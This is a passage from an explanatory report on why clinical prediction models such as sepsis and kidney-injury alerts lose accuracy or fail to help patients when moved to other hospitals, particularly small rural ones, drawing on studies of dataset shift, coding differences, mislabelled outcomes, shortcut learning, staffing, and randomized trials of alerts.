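| Label shift | P(Y), how common the outcome is | How patients with and without the outcome look | Unharmed | Risks too high or too low throughout |
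| Concept shift | P(Y given X), the risk for given inputs | The mix of patients | Can get worse if risk changes more for some patients than for others | Gets worse |

Label shift is the easiest to repair. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated at a hospital where 4% of patients have sepsis, and a hospital where 1% have it installs the same model. If septic patients look the same at both, the second hospital can correct the predictions by multiplying each patient's odds of sepsis by (0.01/0.99) / (0.04/0.96), or about 0.24. A predicted risk of 20%, or odds of 0.25, then becomes odds of 0.06, or a risk of just under 6%. Because all the odds shrink by the same factor, the ranking of patients by risk and the AUROC don't change. A larger share of the alerts will still be false, because sepsis is rarer.

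Covariate shift does more harm in practice than the table implies, because no model estimates risk accurately for every kind of patient. A model trained mostly on people in their fifties bases its predictions for 85-year-olds on few examples, yet they may fill a ward at a rural hospital.

Concept shift can make a model rank patients' risk in the wrong order. Lasko and colleagues discuss models of death from pneumonia that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. This was correct in the training data, because doctors were more likely to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and those patients more often survived. The models were therefore a poor guide to who could safely go home. A hospital without intensive care would probably have a similar problem. A patient there with the same asthma and breathing rate as patients in the training data could be in more danger than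 the model predicts, and would rank below patients who are in less danger. Raising or lowering every patient's predicted risk together can't correct the order.

Butler and colleagues say that several of these shifts usually occur together in health care, and warn that a shift's statistical name doesn't identify its cause. In their invented example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital where the inputs look different. Investigators assume that the patients differ and reweight the data, but this hardly helps. The inputs differ because the hospital uses other monitors, which give different readings for the same patient, so the investigators should have calibrated the measurements.

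### How much of a failure comes from the patients

Reweighting is a useful way to test whether a model is less accurate at a new hospital because the mix of patients is different. Researchers give more weight to the new hospital's patients who resemble those at the old one, and check whether accuracy recovers.

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, studied 10,693 patients who had a heart valve replaced through a catheter at five Dutch hospitals. They trained a model on four of the hospitals to predict death within 30 days, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each hospital had been the test site. At four of the five, the model did worse than it had on held-out patients from the training hospitals. When the researchers reweighted the data to make the patient groups similar, the gap shrank or disappeared at three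 of those four, which suggests that much of the drop came from differences in the patients.

That is not very reassuring for a hospital whose patients are different, because errors at all five hospitals were markedly larger for the patients least like the training patients. The researchers measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and what happened. For a rare outcome such as death, this score tends to rise with the death rate, so part of the difference may only mean that the unusual patients were sicker.

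Unlike most hospitals, the Dutch hospitals also reported to a single national registry, which gave them a detailed dictionary of what each entry meant. This removed many differences in measurement and coding, leaving the patients as the main possible difference between them.

Without such a registry, a model can perform much worse at other hospitals. In *When Validation Fails*, Azam and Singh (2025) trained a model to predict average blood pressure from other recorded data, using 7,167 intensive care patients from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston records in MIMIC-IV. They tested it on 1,060 patients from eICU, the database of 208 American hospitals that Brown and colleagues also used. They measured R², the share of the variation between patients that a model explains. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than predicting the average for everyone.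 For systolic pressure, R² fell from 0.248 in Boston to −0.024 in eICU, so predicting the average for every eICU patient would have been slightly more accurate than using the model.

Azam and Singh tried several fixes. Some inputs were missing from eICU, so they rebuilt the model with only 16 inputs that both databases recorded, but R² was −0.115. Reweighting the Boston patients to resemble the eICU patients gave an R² of −0.141. Recalibration raised R² to 0.024 at best, but they fitted the correction to Boston data, so this is weak evidence of what recalibration on local patients could achieve.

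The model was weak even in Boston, and only about a fifth of the eICU patients the researchers first extracted had complete data, so the exact size of the drop is not very informative. The failure of reweighting is more informative because another study had a similar result. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* found that models generally did worse at other hospitals than at the ones where they were trained, and that adjusting for differences in patients' recorded characteristics hardly helped. The exception was one hospital where readmissions were easier to predict and models from elsewhere did reasonably well.

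Differences in patient mix therefore seem to explain most of a model's failure when hospitals record the same things in the same way, but much less of it when they don't.

### What staff measure, and when

A record contains only what someone decided to measure. As Lasko and colleagues point out, staff often order a test because they suspect the result will be abnormal, so the absence of a test is also information about the patient. What a missing test indicates depends on local habits. A blood count may be missing because the patient looked too well to need one or because the laboratory is slow, and the model receives the same empty field in both cases.

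When Epic tested version 2 of its sepsis model, scores from a patient's first hour varied too much if no complete blood count was available, and the company advises against using them. Wong and colleagues followed this advice and so excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that first hour without a blood count. Their thresholds catch 60% of the remaining cases. The last column of the table shows the percentage of all cases caught if the excluded patients count as missed.

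| Health system | Septic encounters excluded | Share of all septic encounters caught |
|---|---|---|
| Emory Healthcare | 9.8% | 54% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 15.4% | 51% |
| MetroHealth | 20.0% | 48% |
| University of Michigan | 30.1% | 42% |

Many of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that staff needed no alert. Even so, a hospital that expects the model to catch 60% of its sepsis cases could find it catches closer to 40%. Wong and colleagues attribute the differences between hospitals to how they organise care, how many patients they see and how quickly they get laboratory results.

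All four systems are large, so the consequences for a small hospital have to be inferred. A 20-bed hospital might have no laboratory technician on site after 10 p.m. Suppose a man with a fever arrives at 2 a.m. The nurse draws blood at 2:15, the technician drives in, and the blood count is ready at 3:40. If he meets the criteria for sepsis at 2:50, he will have had no reliable score by then. If he meets them at 3:30, he will have had half an hour of scores calculated without a blood count, and Wong and colleagues don't report how accurate such scores are. If he had come at 2 p.m., the count might have been ready within 45 minutes. The model would therefore be least useful at night, when the fewest people are around to notice a patient it has missed.

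However, a small hospital isn't necessarily slow. The system with the most exclusions was Michigan's large teaching hospital, and a quiet emergency department may draw blood sooner than a crowded one. Any hospital can check by measuring, for each hour of the day, how long after arrival its patients' blood counts come back.

Differences in how staff take a measurement can also make a model fail. Butler and colleagues give the example of the Glasgow coma scale, a measure of consciousness that different staff can score differently for the same patient.

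### Codes, units and empty fields

Even if two hospitals run the same test at the same moment, the result must still be matched to the correct model input. Most laboratories label their tests with LOINC, a standard set of codes, but Lasko and colleagues note that two hospitals can use different LOINC codes for equivalent tests. They add that even within one dataset, results can appear in different units, which are sometimes mislabelled.

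*Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury prediction* shows how coding differences can affect a model. Its six sites had already converted their records to a shared research format, but each used a different set of codes for injectable vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. Some codes name a specific product and others a broader category. Only the training site's codes seemed to provide a strong enough signal for the model to detect, so patients at other sites could receive the same drug without the model detecting it. The sites also differed in whether the laboratory glucose test or the automated test-strip one mattered for predictions.

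Some mapping errors are easy to notice. A lactate level of 9 milligrams per decilitre is normal and equals about 1 millimole per litre. If a hospital feeds the 9 unconverted into a model that uses millimoles per litre, the model will score a healthy patient like someone in shock. Staff would soon complain about the false alerts.

An empty field is more dangerous because it causes no complaints. Suppose a laboratory buys a new analyser that sends its results under a new test name. The old field stays blank, and the model scores every patient as if nobody had ordered the test. Scores drop a little and alerts become rarer. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, a Mass General Brigham study, treated a blank oxygen field as meaning that the patient was breathing room air. This is sensible where nurses fill in the field whenever they give oxygen. At a hospital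 where they record oxygen in a free-text note instead, the model would score a patient on high-flow oxygen as if they were breathing room air.

Carefully mapping one hospital's records to another's can solve much of this. *Transporting an Artificial Intelligence Model to Predict Emergency Cesarean Delivery* describes moving models of labour between two hospitals after adjusting for differences in how each recorded labour. It concludes that a hospital with little data can benefit from a larger hospital's work, but only if someone investigates the individual inputs and local protocols. A small hospital may have no staff available to do this.

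### Patients recorded as not septic

Errors in the outcome are harder to find than errors in the inputs because researchers check the model against the outcome. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if staff had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. They acknowledge that this definition leaves out anyone with sepsis whom staff never treated for it.

Like the CDC's definition, this one could leave transferred patients uncounted. For example, an 80-year-old woman with pneumonia and low blood pressure comes to a critical access hospital at midnight. The model raises an alert, the doctor takes a culture and gives one dose of an antibiotic, and at 2 a.m. an ambulance takes her to a regional hospital, where she gets her second dose. By this definition she did not have sepsis at the first hospital, so the model's correct alert counts as a false alarm there.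 At the second hospital she may meet the criteria before the model produces a score. A study like Wong's would then exclude her, so neither hospital's sepsis cases would include her.

If a small hospital's records label transferred septic patients as not septic, testing a model against those labels will underestimate the model's positive predictive value (PPV). The effect on sensitivity is harder to predict, because the count of septic patients omits both transferred patients the model caught and those it missed. Retraining on these labels would be worse, because the hospital transfers its sickest patients and the new model would learn to give similar patients lower scores. To prevent this, the hospital would have to obtain each patient's diagnosis from the receiving hospital, or at least leave transferred patients out of the "not septic" group.

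Labels can also be mistimed. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that gives three hours' warning of Sepsis-3 would therefore be about four hours late by their standard. Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case in a survey than when busy with many patients, so the real gap could be smaller.

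Even an outcome recorded as a number can depend on local practice. *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection* tested a model that predicts which patients will stay in hospital for more than four days after lung surgery, and the model was less accurate at another hospital. The researchers note that length of stay also depends on discharge rules, how doctors manage chest tubes, the patient's support at home and how the hospital manages its beds. A rural surgeon might well keep a patient an extra night because home is two hours away. The patients and the blood pressure records also differed between the hospitals, and the researchers could not tell how much each difference contributed to the loss of accuracy.

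### Scores that follow the doctor's suspicion

Some model inputs reflect what a doctor already suspects. For example, version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model uses antibiotics as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and starts antibiotics, the score rises, and she may get an alert about a patient she is already treating.

Kamran and colleagues measured how much of version 1's accuracy came from this. Besides cut-offs at discharge and when the patient met the sepsis criteria, they tried an earlier one, at the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. They treated that order as the first sign that staff were acting on a suspicion of sepsis. For each hospitalization, they used the highest score before the cut-off. The table gives sensitivity and PPV at an alert threshold of 6.

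| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Its PPV of 5% was no higher than the share of all patients who developed sepsis, so an alert at that stage gave staff no information. The blood culture order mattered most. Excluding scores recorded after it lowered the AUROC to 0.53, while excluding scores recorded after an order for fluids barely changed it. This affected most patients with sepsis, since 85% of them had some sign of treatment before they met the criteria. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’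 suspicions* that some of the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

The evaluation method probably lowered the AUROC, which at 0.47 would normally mean that the model ranks patients backwards. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, so their scores had little time to rise before the cut-off. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, so many of them had days to reach a high score. The model may therefore have ranked patients slightly better than 0.47 suggests. But the short time before the cut-off can't account for the whole drop from 0.62, because it affected that figure too.

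Version 2 depends much less on such signals. When Wong and colleagues excluded all scores recorded after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at the four health systems, to between 0.80 and 0.90. But at Mass General Brigham, it ranked patients much less accurately before the first lactate order.

A model that relies on doctors' orders will also perform worse at other hospitals, because ordering habits differ. If doctors at one hospital order lactate for nearly everyone with a fever, an order there is weaker evidence of severe illness than at a hospital where doctors order it only for patients who look gravely ill. At a small hospital where one doctor covers both the emergency department and the ward at night, orders may come late. The model's score would then rise late too, in a setting where an early warning would be most valuable.

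### Patterns that belong to one hospital

Doctors' orders have some connection with illness, but a model can also learn patterns that have none, which researchers call shortcuts. One example is the hip fracture model, whose accuracy came largely from how one hospital handled its patients. Citing a 2018 chest X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, Lasko and colleagues also say that a model trained on data from several hospitals can easily infer which hospital each patient came from and use that to predict disease.

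In a hypothetical example, two hospitals each supply 1,000 chest X-rays, and 30% of patients at the first have pneumonia, compared with 2% at the second. A model can recognise the hospital from the look of the image, without using any information from the lungs, and give every patient from the first hospital a high score and every patient from the second a low one. Its AUROC would be 0.76 on the combined images, which would be acceptable in many studies, but 0.5 at either hospital alone, which is no better than chance.

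Lasko and colleagues object to calling this cheating, because a radiologist also wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why, and a model can't distinguish facts about disease from facts about how a hospital works. Their argument is reasonable at the hospital where the model was trained, but the information loses its value when another hospital uses the model.

Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, built three versions of a model that uses the first 48 hours of intensive care data to predict death in hospital. The first used mainly the latest value of each measurement. The second added how the values had changed, and the third also added when and how often staff had taken the measurements. Pike trained all three on 7,762 patients at the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC, then tested them on later patients there and on patients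 at 204 other hospitals in the eICU database.

| Inputs | AUROC, same hospital later | AUROC, 204 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Plus changes over time | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Plus timing and frequency of measurement | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Changes in a patient's values were useful everywhere. The timing of the measurements helped only in Boston, where nurses' reasons for checking a patient more often presumably stay much the same from year to year. Elsewhere it made almost no difference on average. When Pike weighted small and large hospitals equally, adding the timing made predictions slightly worse.

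Models that used the timing were also more sensitive to missing data. When Pike deleted the last 12 hours of measurements from the eICU records, the third version's predictions worsened much more than the second's. Something similar could happen at a hospital where nurses take fewer readings overnight, though real gaps in a record are less arbitrary than deleted ones. The study covers only patients who stayed in intensive care for at least two days, and many small hospitals send such patients elsewhere.

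### Training models to withstand a move

Lasko and colleagues doubt that removing hospital-specific patterns from clinical records before training can prevent these failures. They argue that local practice affects nearly every recorded item, so removing everything it affects would leave the model with very little information. The results so far support them. Azam and Singh's model still failed when it used only the 16 inputs that both databases recorded, and cutting the Oxford model's inputs made it less accurate even in Oxford.

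Training on many hospitals has worked better. When Pike trained the models on eICU patients instead, the timing of measurements improved predictions both at eICU hospitals that had supplied no training data and in Boston. This held even when Pike cut the training set to 7,762 patients, the size of the Boston set. Adding more Boston patients to that set didn't clearly help. The variety of hospitals therefore seems to have mattered more than the number of patients. Pike cautions that the two databases also differ in their patients and definitions, which could explain part of the result.

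Training a model on data from a few more hospitals may not make it work at a new one. According to Lasko and colleagues, adding a second site's data to the training set usually restores performance at that site, but at a third site the model can again do little better than guessing. A vendor that trains on data from three large teaching hospitals has covered little of the variety that small hospitals would add.

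Another approach is to train the model to predict staff behaviour as well as patient outcomes. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, built a neural network that predicts death, when the next laboratory tests will come and which ones will be missing. They trained it on intensive care patients admitted on weekdays and tested it on those admitted at weekends, when the pattern of testing is different. Its predictions held up better under this change than those of models that left out the testing process. But all the patients came from MIMIC-III, which covers a single hospital, and the change from weekdays to weekends there is much smaller than a change of hospital.

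Lasko and colleagues propose splitting the model into two parts. The first would translate one hospital's records into a description of the patient's actual condition, and each hospital would train its own. The second would predict the outcome from that description, and all hospitals could share it. They know of no full implementation for health records, but a study of eye scans shows the potential. Its developers built a model to decide which patients needed a specialist, with one part to mark the layers of tissue in a scan and another to judge disease from those layers. The model had an error rate of 5.5% on the type of scanner it was trained on and 46% on another type. Retraining only the first part on scans from the second type cut that error rate to 3%.

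Experts could mark the tissue layers in an eye scan by hand to train the first part because the layers are visible, but nobody can mark a patient's true condition in a hospital record this way. Each hospital would also need enough of its own data to train the first part, and a hospital with 25 beds may not have enough.

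## How do staffing and workflow decide whether an alert helps?

A model that ranks patients well at a new hospital helps them only if someone there acts on its alerts. The clearest example is an alert for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, which didn't help patients even though nearly every one it flagged had the condition. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested it at six hospitals of the Yale New Haven system. The alert was accurate because it used no machine learning and instead applied a standard definition of the condition, a set rise in creatinine, which is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood.

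### An accurate alert with no benefit

The record software randomly assigned 6,030 patients with kidney injury to an alert group or to usual care. In the alert group, a pop-up with a link to suggested tests appeared when anyone who could write orders opened the patient's chart. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed more severe kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of the usual-care group.

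Staff did respond to the alerts. Within a day, they ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients in the alert group, compared with 34.8% in the usual care group, and they recorded a diagnosis of kidney injury more often in the alert group. But kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment, and Wilson and colleagues warn that an alert for it might prompt unnecessary or even harmful actions. Sepsis alerts have an advantage because doctors can respond with antibiotics.

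At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients in the alert group died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 under usual care (8.6%). At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died in the alert group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had planned to examine each hospital separately, but they grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. It is also hard to explain how a pop-up could nearly double deaths, and the extra tests and fluids did not seem to account for it. Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021) quotes Wilson as saying "we don't have one clear culprit". Teaching hospitals usually have trainee doctors on the wards day and night, which may have made alerts safer there, but the trial did not test this. The result is a reason to watch for harm at smaller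 hospitals, but it does not prove that alerts cause it.

The later meta-analysis *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) supports the main finding. It combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths with alerts. Kidney injury was less likely to worsen in patients with alerts, but these patients also received more dialysis and more specialist consultations.

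### From alert to treatment at 2 a.m.

The woman with a urinary infection in the opening example got antibiotics quickly because a nurse saw the alert and a doctor was close by. Suppose she is instead in a 25-bed hospital at 2 a.m., with no intensivist (a doctor who specialises in intensive care) and no rapid response team. Federal rules allow a critical access hospital to cover emergencies with a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant who is on call and can arrive within 30 minutes, or 60 in the most remote areas. The table gives plausible examples of what could delay her treatment.

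| Step | What it requires | What could delay it at night |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises | Recent vital signs and laboratory results | Nobody has measured her pulse since 10 p.m. |
| Someone sees the alert | A nurse at a screen or carrying a phone | Both nurses are in other patients' rooms |
| Someone judges it | Time to examine her and experience of sepsis | The nurse sees only a few septic patients a year |
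| Someone orders treatment | A clinician who can prescribe | The only doctor is treating a car crash victim |
| Staff treat her | Laboratory tests, antibiotics, a free pair of hands | The technician is at home and the pharmacy is closed |
| She moves to intensive care | A bed elsewhere and an ambulance crew | The nearest hospital is full, or the ambulance is two hours away |

Losses at each step from detection to treatment add up. Suppose a hospital has 100 sepsis cases a year, about the rate at each of Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals, and the model flags 60 cases in time. A nurse promptly sees 80% of those alerts and reaches someone who can prescribe for 70% of the ones she sees. In half of those cases, treatment starts earlier than it would have without the alert, so the alert speeds up care for about 17 patients a year. A model that flagged 70 cases in time would raise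 this to about 20. Keeping the old model but reaching a prescriber 90% of the time would raise it to about 22, without any extra false alarms.

These percentages are invented, but they show why a hospital should look for its weakest step before paying for a more accurate model. Cheap repairs include a standing order that lets nurses draw blood for cultures and lactate before the doctor arrives, and sending the alert to the phone of whoever is on call.

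A hospital can also contract with intensive care staff at a distant centre, who read the patient's record and see her by video. They can assess the alert and, if the hospital has authorised them, order treatment. They can't put in a drip or find an ambulance, so the hospital still needs someone at the bedside and an agreement with a larger hospital to take its sickest patients.

### Three studies that found fewer deaths

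Most research on sepsis models measures only accuracy. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies and found that most tested models only on past records. The few studies that followed patients' outcomes come mainly from hospitals with far more staff than a critical access hospital.

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model developed at Johns Hopkins, monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals for a study published in 2022. The researchers focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis who set off an alert before receiving antibiotics. Their in-hospital mortality, adjusted for how ill they were, was 3.3 percentage points lower if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than if nobody did.

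All these patients had an alert, so the study compares quick responses with slow or absent ones, not having an alert with having none. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, rates the study at serious risk of bias because staff may respond faster to patients who are more obviously ill or more clearly infected, or on better-staffed shifts. Obviously ill patients are more likely to die, which would make quick responses look worse, while good staffing would make them look better. For a small hospital, staffing is the most important of these factors. A ward with enough nurses to confirm alerts promptly probably gives better care in other ways too, which may account for some of the 3.3 points.

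*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a non-teaching community hospital that used TREWS. It had 285 beds and its own intensive care unit, so even this community hospital could do much more after an alert than a 25-bed hospital could.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,217 patients with sepsis treated before or after two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego introduced a model called COMPOSER. The alerts went to nurses because they open charts often, while an emergency doctor with 15 to 20 patients might not open the right chart in time. Nurses answered more than half of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately, and closed about 6% without answering. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month.

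In the five months after the alerts launched, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model based on earlier trends had predicted 11.4%, so the researchers estimate that mortality fell by 1.9 points, or 22 lives. But mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from a predicted increase that did not happen. Expecting an increase was reasonable, since the alerts ran from December to April and the model adjusted for season, but the result depends heavily on that forecast. The departments kept no comparison group without alerts.

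COMPOSER also seems to have improved treatment, with 53.4% of patients receiving all the recommended early sepsis care, compared with an expected 48.4%. Patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses said they would notify a doctor, though nurses may have said this for the clearest cases. The fall in deaths was statistically significant only at the safety-net hospital, not at the highly specialised one. That is encouraging for hospitals with fewer specialists, but both sites belonged to a large academic centre with a strong interest in sepsis and health data.

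The third study, from RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers in New Jersey, mainly changed how hospitals responded to the model's scores. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes how 11 hospitals had the Epic Deterioration Index notify rapid response teams on their phones whenever a patient's score passed 60, so nobody on the ward had to see the score or decide to call. Among the 23,132 high-risk patients studied, the share evaluated by a rapid response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and in-hospital mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower.

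Pennic writes that the study "proved" the alerts caused this reduction, but a before-and-after comparison can't prove it. With a baseline mortality of 23.1%, 18% lower odds means about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients, while the teams evaluated about 12 more patients per 100. If those extra evaluations explained the whole reduction, roughly one in four of them would have saved a life, which seems too many. The notifications may also have brought teams to the bedside earlier or made ward staff more watchful, and other care may have improved during the several years of the project. A hospital without a rapid response team would lack the part of this programme that most plausibly helped.

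The 2023 review *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* shows that before-and-after results can be misleading. Five groups had reported hospital mortality after introducing deterioration models. Mortality fell in four, but the change was statistically significant in only one. In that study, deaths also fell among patients who had not triggered alerts, so staff training or a general focus on deteriorating patients could explain the improvement.

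### What randomized trials found

Randomized trials avoid much of this problem. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, seven of ten earlier non-randomized studies of kidney alerts reported better patient outcomes, while three randomized trials found less benefit and possible harm. This difference suggests that non-randomized studies can overstate the benefit of alerts, so those of sepsis and deterioration alerts may also be too favourable.

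There are few randomized trials of sepsis alerts, but some are encouraging. Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, describe a trial of a machine-learning alert in one Thai emergency department. With the alert, 68% of patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60% under usual care. The department belonged to a large specialist hospital, and faster antibiotics do not prove that more patients survived. Boussina and colleagues mention a small randomized project at a single centre in which patients spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could use Epic's sepsis score. Patients benefited despite the model's weak results elsewhere, but one small project is not enough to predict results at other hospitals.

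The largest trial, SCREEN, used no AI. It covered about 60,000 adults on 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals from 2019 to 2021. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* reports that the wards introduced an electronic alert in random order, five at a time, every two months. The alert went off when a patient reached two points on qSOFA, a simple score that gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion.

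Fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days on wards with the alert, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024). Patients with alerts were also more likely to have a lactate test and intravenous fluids. Alerts went to both the patient's nurse and physician, who were trained to respond and expected to acknowledge each one, according to NEJM Journal Watch. So a rule that a nurse can work out in seconds did well where two people knew they were responsible for responding. The trial can't separate the effect of the rule from that of the training. It also ran through the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospital care was changing quickly.

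AI alerts also reduced deaths in a randomized trial. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports on 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients whose heart tracings were analyzed by a model. In the alert group, when the model predicted a high risk of death, it sent a warning directly to a participating physician, who could examine the patient and change the treatment.

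An alert is likely to help most where staff might miss a patient who is getting worse but could treat her once they knew. A small hospital may meet the first condition much more often than the second. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, a 2022 meta-analysis, linked automated sepsis alerts to lower mortality, but found less benefit in intensive care than in emergency departments and on wards. The researchers suggest this is because intensive care units already watch patients closely. By that reasoning, an alert could be especially valuable on a rural ward at night, where there are long gaps between checks, but the wards in these studies had doctors to call.

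### Ignored alerts, needless treatment and false reassurance

A hospital also has to consider the harms of alerts, including alert fatigue. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of their Epic sepsis alerts in 2023, and attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as well as the model. Nurses at San Diego answered about 94% of COMPOSER's alerts. The two tools differed in many ways, but the San Diego nurses received few alerts and had a clear task when one appeared.

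Repeated alerts can add up quickly. In the Yale kidney trial, the software generated 226,316 alerts for 6,030 patients, or about 38 per patient, including those it recorded silently for the usual care group. The total was this high even though the software stopped showing the alert to a clinician for 48 hours after they responded to it.

If a small hospital gets about two sepsis alerts a day and each takes 15 minutes to check, the extra work is only about half an hour, which most wards can manage. But so few of the alerts are correct that nurses may have stopped hurrying to the bedside by the time the first real case comes.

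Acting on every alert can cause other harms. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* notes that screening may increase antibiotic use and infections with drug-resistant bacteria. Where sepsis is rare, even careful doctors could prescribe many needless antibiotics. If they gave antibiotics after only one in ten false alarms, a hospital with 11 false alarms per true one would give about one needless course for every septic patient the model flagged. Boussina and colleagues did not measure what happened to patients without sepsis, so their study can't show whether COMPOSER caused such harm alongside its benefits.

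False alarms can also lead to needless transfers. At a large hospital, a cautious doctor can move a patient to intensive care down the corridor and back the next morning. At a remote hospital, an equally cautious doctor may have to send the patient 80 miles by ambulance, away from her family, which may leave the county with no ambulance for several hours.

A low score can also falsely reassure staff. A nurse may think a patient looks unwell, see a low score and decide not to wake the doctor. A model with 60% sensitivity misses four in ten cases, so a low score should never outweigh her judgement. This harm is hard to measure because staff rarely record a decision not to call. A hospital can reduce the risk by telling staff that they may call for help whatever the score, and by training them on cases that the model missed.

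### Eye screening in Thailand and an AI assistant in Nairobi

Studies of AI tools in poorer countries show the same problems in clinics with few specialists. In 2020, Google researchers published a field study of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed patients' eyes, and the system assessed whether each patient needed to see a specialist. It had matched specialists' accuracy on good images, but nurses often worked in rooms that were not dark enough, and it rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Patients with rejected images were supposed to see a specialist elsewhere, even if a nurse saw nothing wrong. Slow internet also made patients wait longer. The system may have improved since then, but better software would not fix the lighting in clinics or the distance to specialists.

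Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, had a similar problem. Many of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor. Penda's AI Consult tool uses a large language model from OpenAI to check their notes and decisions. According to *How Penda Health Leverages AI to Enhance Clinical Safety* (Thitu, 2025), clinicians had to ask the first version for advice, and few did because asking interrupted their work. The later version runs in the background and, according to OpenAI, responds only when it detects a possible error.

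Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied this version in 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* repeats these figures while arguing for caution. Penda actively encouraged clinicians to use the tool, so the results reflect that encouragement as well as the software. Nearly all the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

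A randomized trial then tested whether patients did better with the tool. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it from April to July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI. The AI group's patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't prove that the tool helped patients, but it doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

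This is consistent with the earlier study. Most primary care patients recover even if the clinician makes a mistake, so preventing mistakes may save few of them from treatment failure. The tool also improved the clinical officers' notes without making visits noticeably longer, and it cost about four US cents per patient.

However, staff often did not follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had given its most serious warning and judged its advice safe and appropriate in 918. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officers' choices unjustified in 716 cases. A more accurate tool would have changed little in most of these cases, because the advice was already good.

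The tool may also have falsely reassured clinical officers, who may have looked less carefully because they expected it to warn them. They classed 50% of the eligible patients in the AI group as at risk of diabetes, compared with 54% in the other group. But the trial compared so many outcomes that this small difference could easily be due to chance.

Individual patients can still benefit greatly when the rest of the care is available. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. For more common conditions, patients often did not get the next test or treatment. In both groups of the trial, only 5% to 6% of patients classed as at risk of diabetes were tested for it, and only about a fifth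 of those newly diagnosed with high blood pressure started treatment.

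## How can a small hospital test a model on its own patients?

A hospital can run the model on its own patients for some months without showing anyone the scores, to find many of these problems before any nurse sees an alert. Suppose a 25-bed hospital does this with a vendor's sepsis model. The hospital sees about 11,000 patients a year, mostly in its emergency department, and about 100 of them have sepsis.

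### Before the model runs

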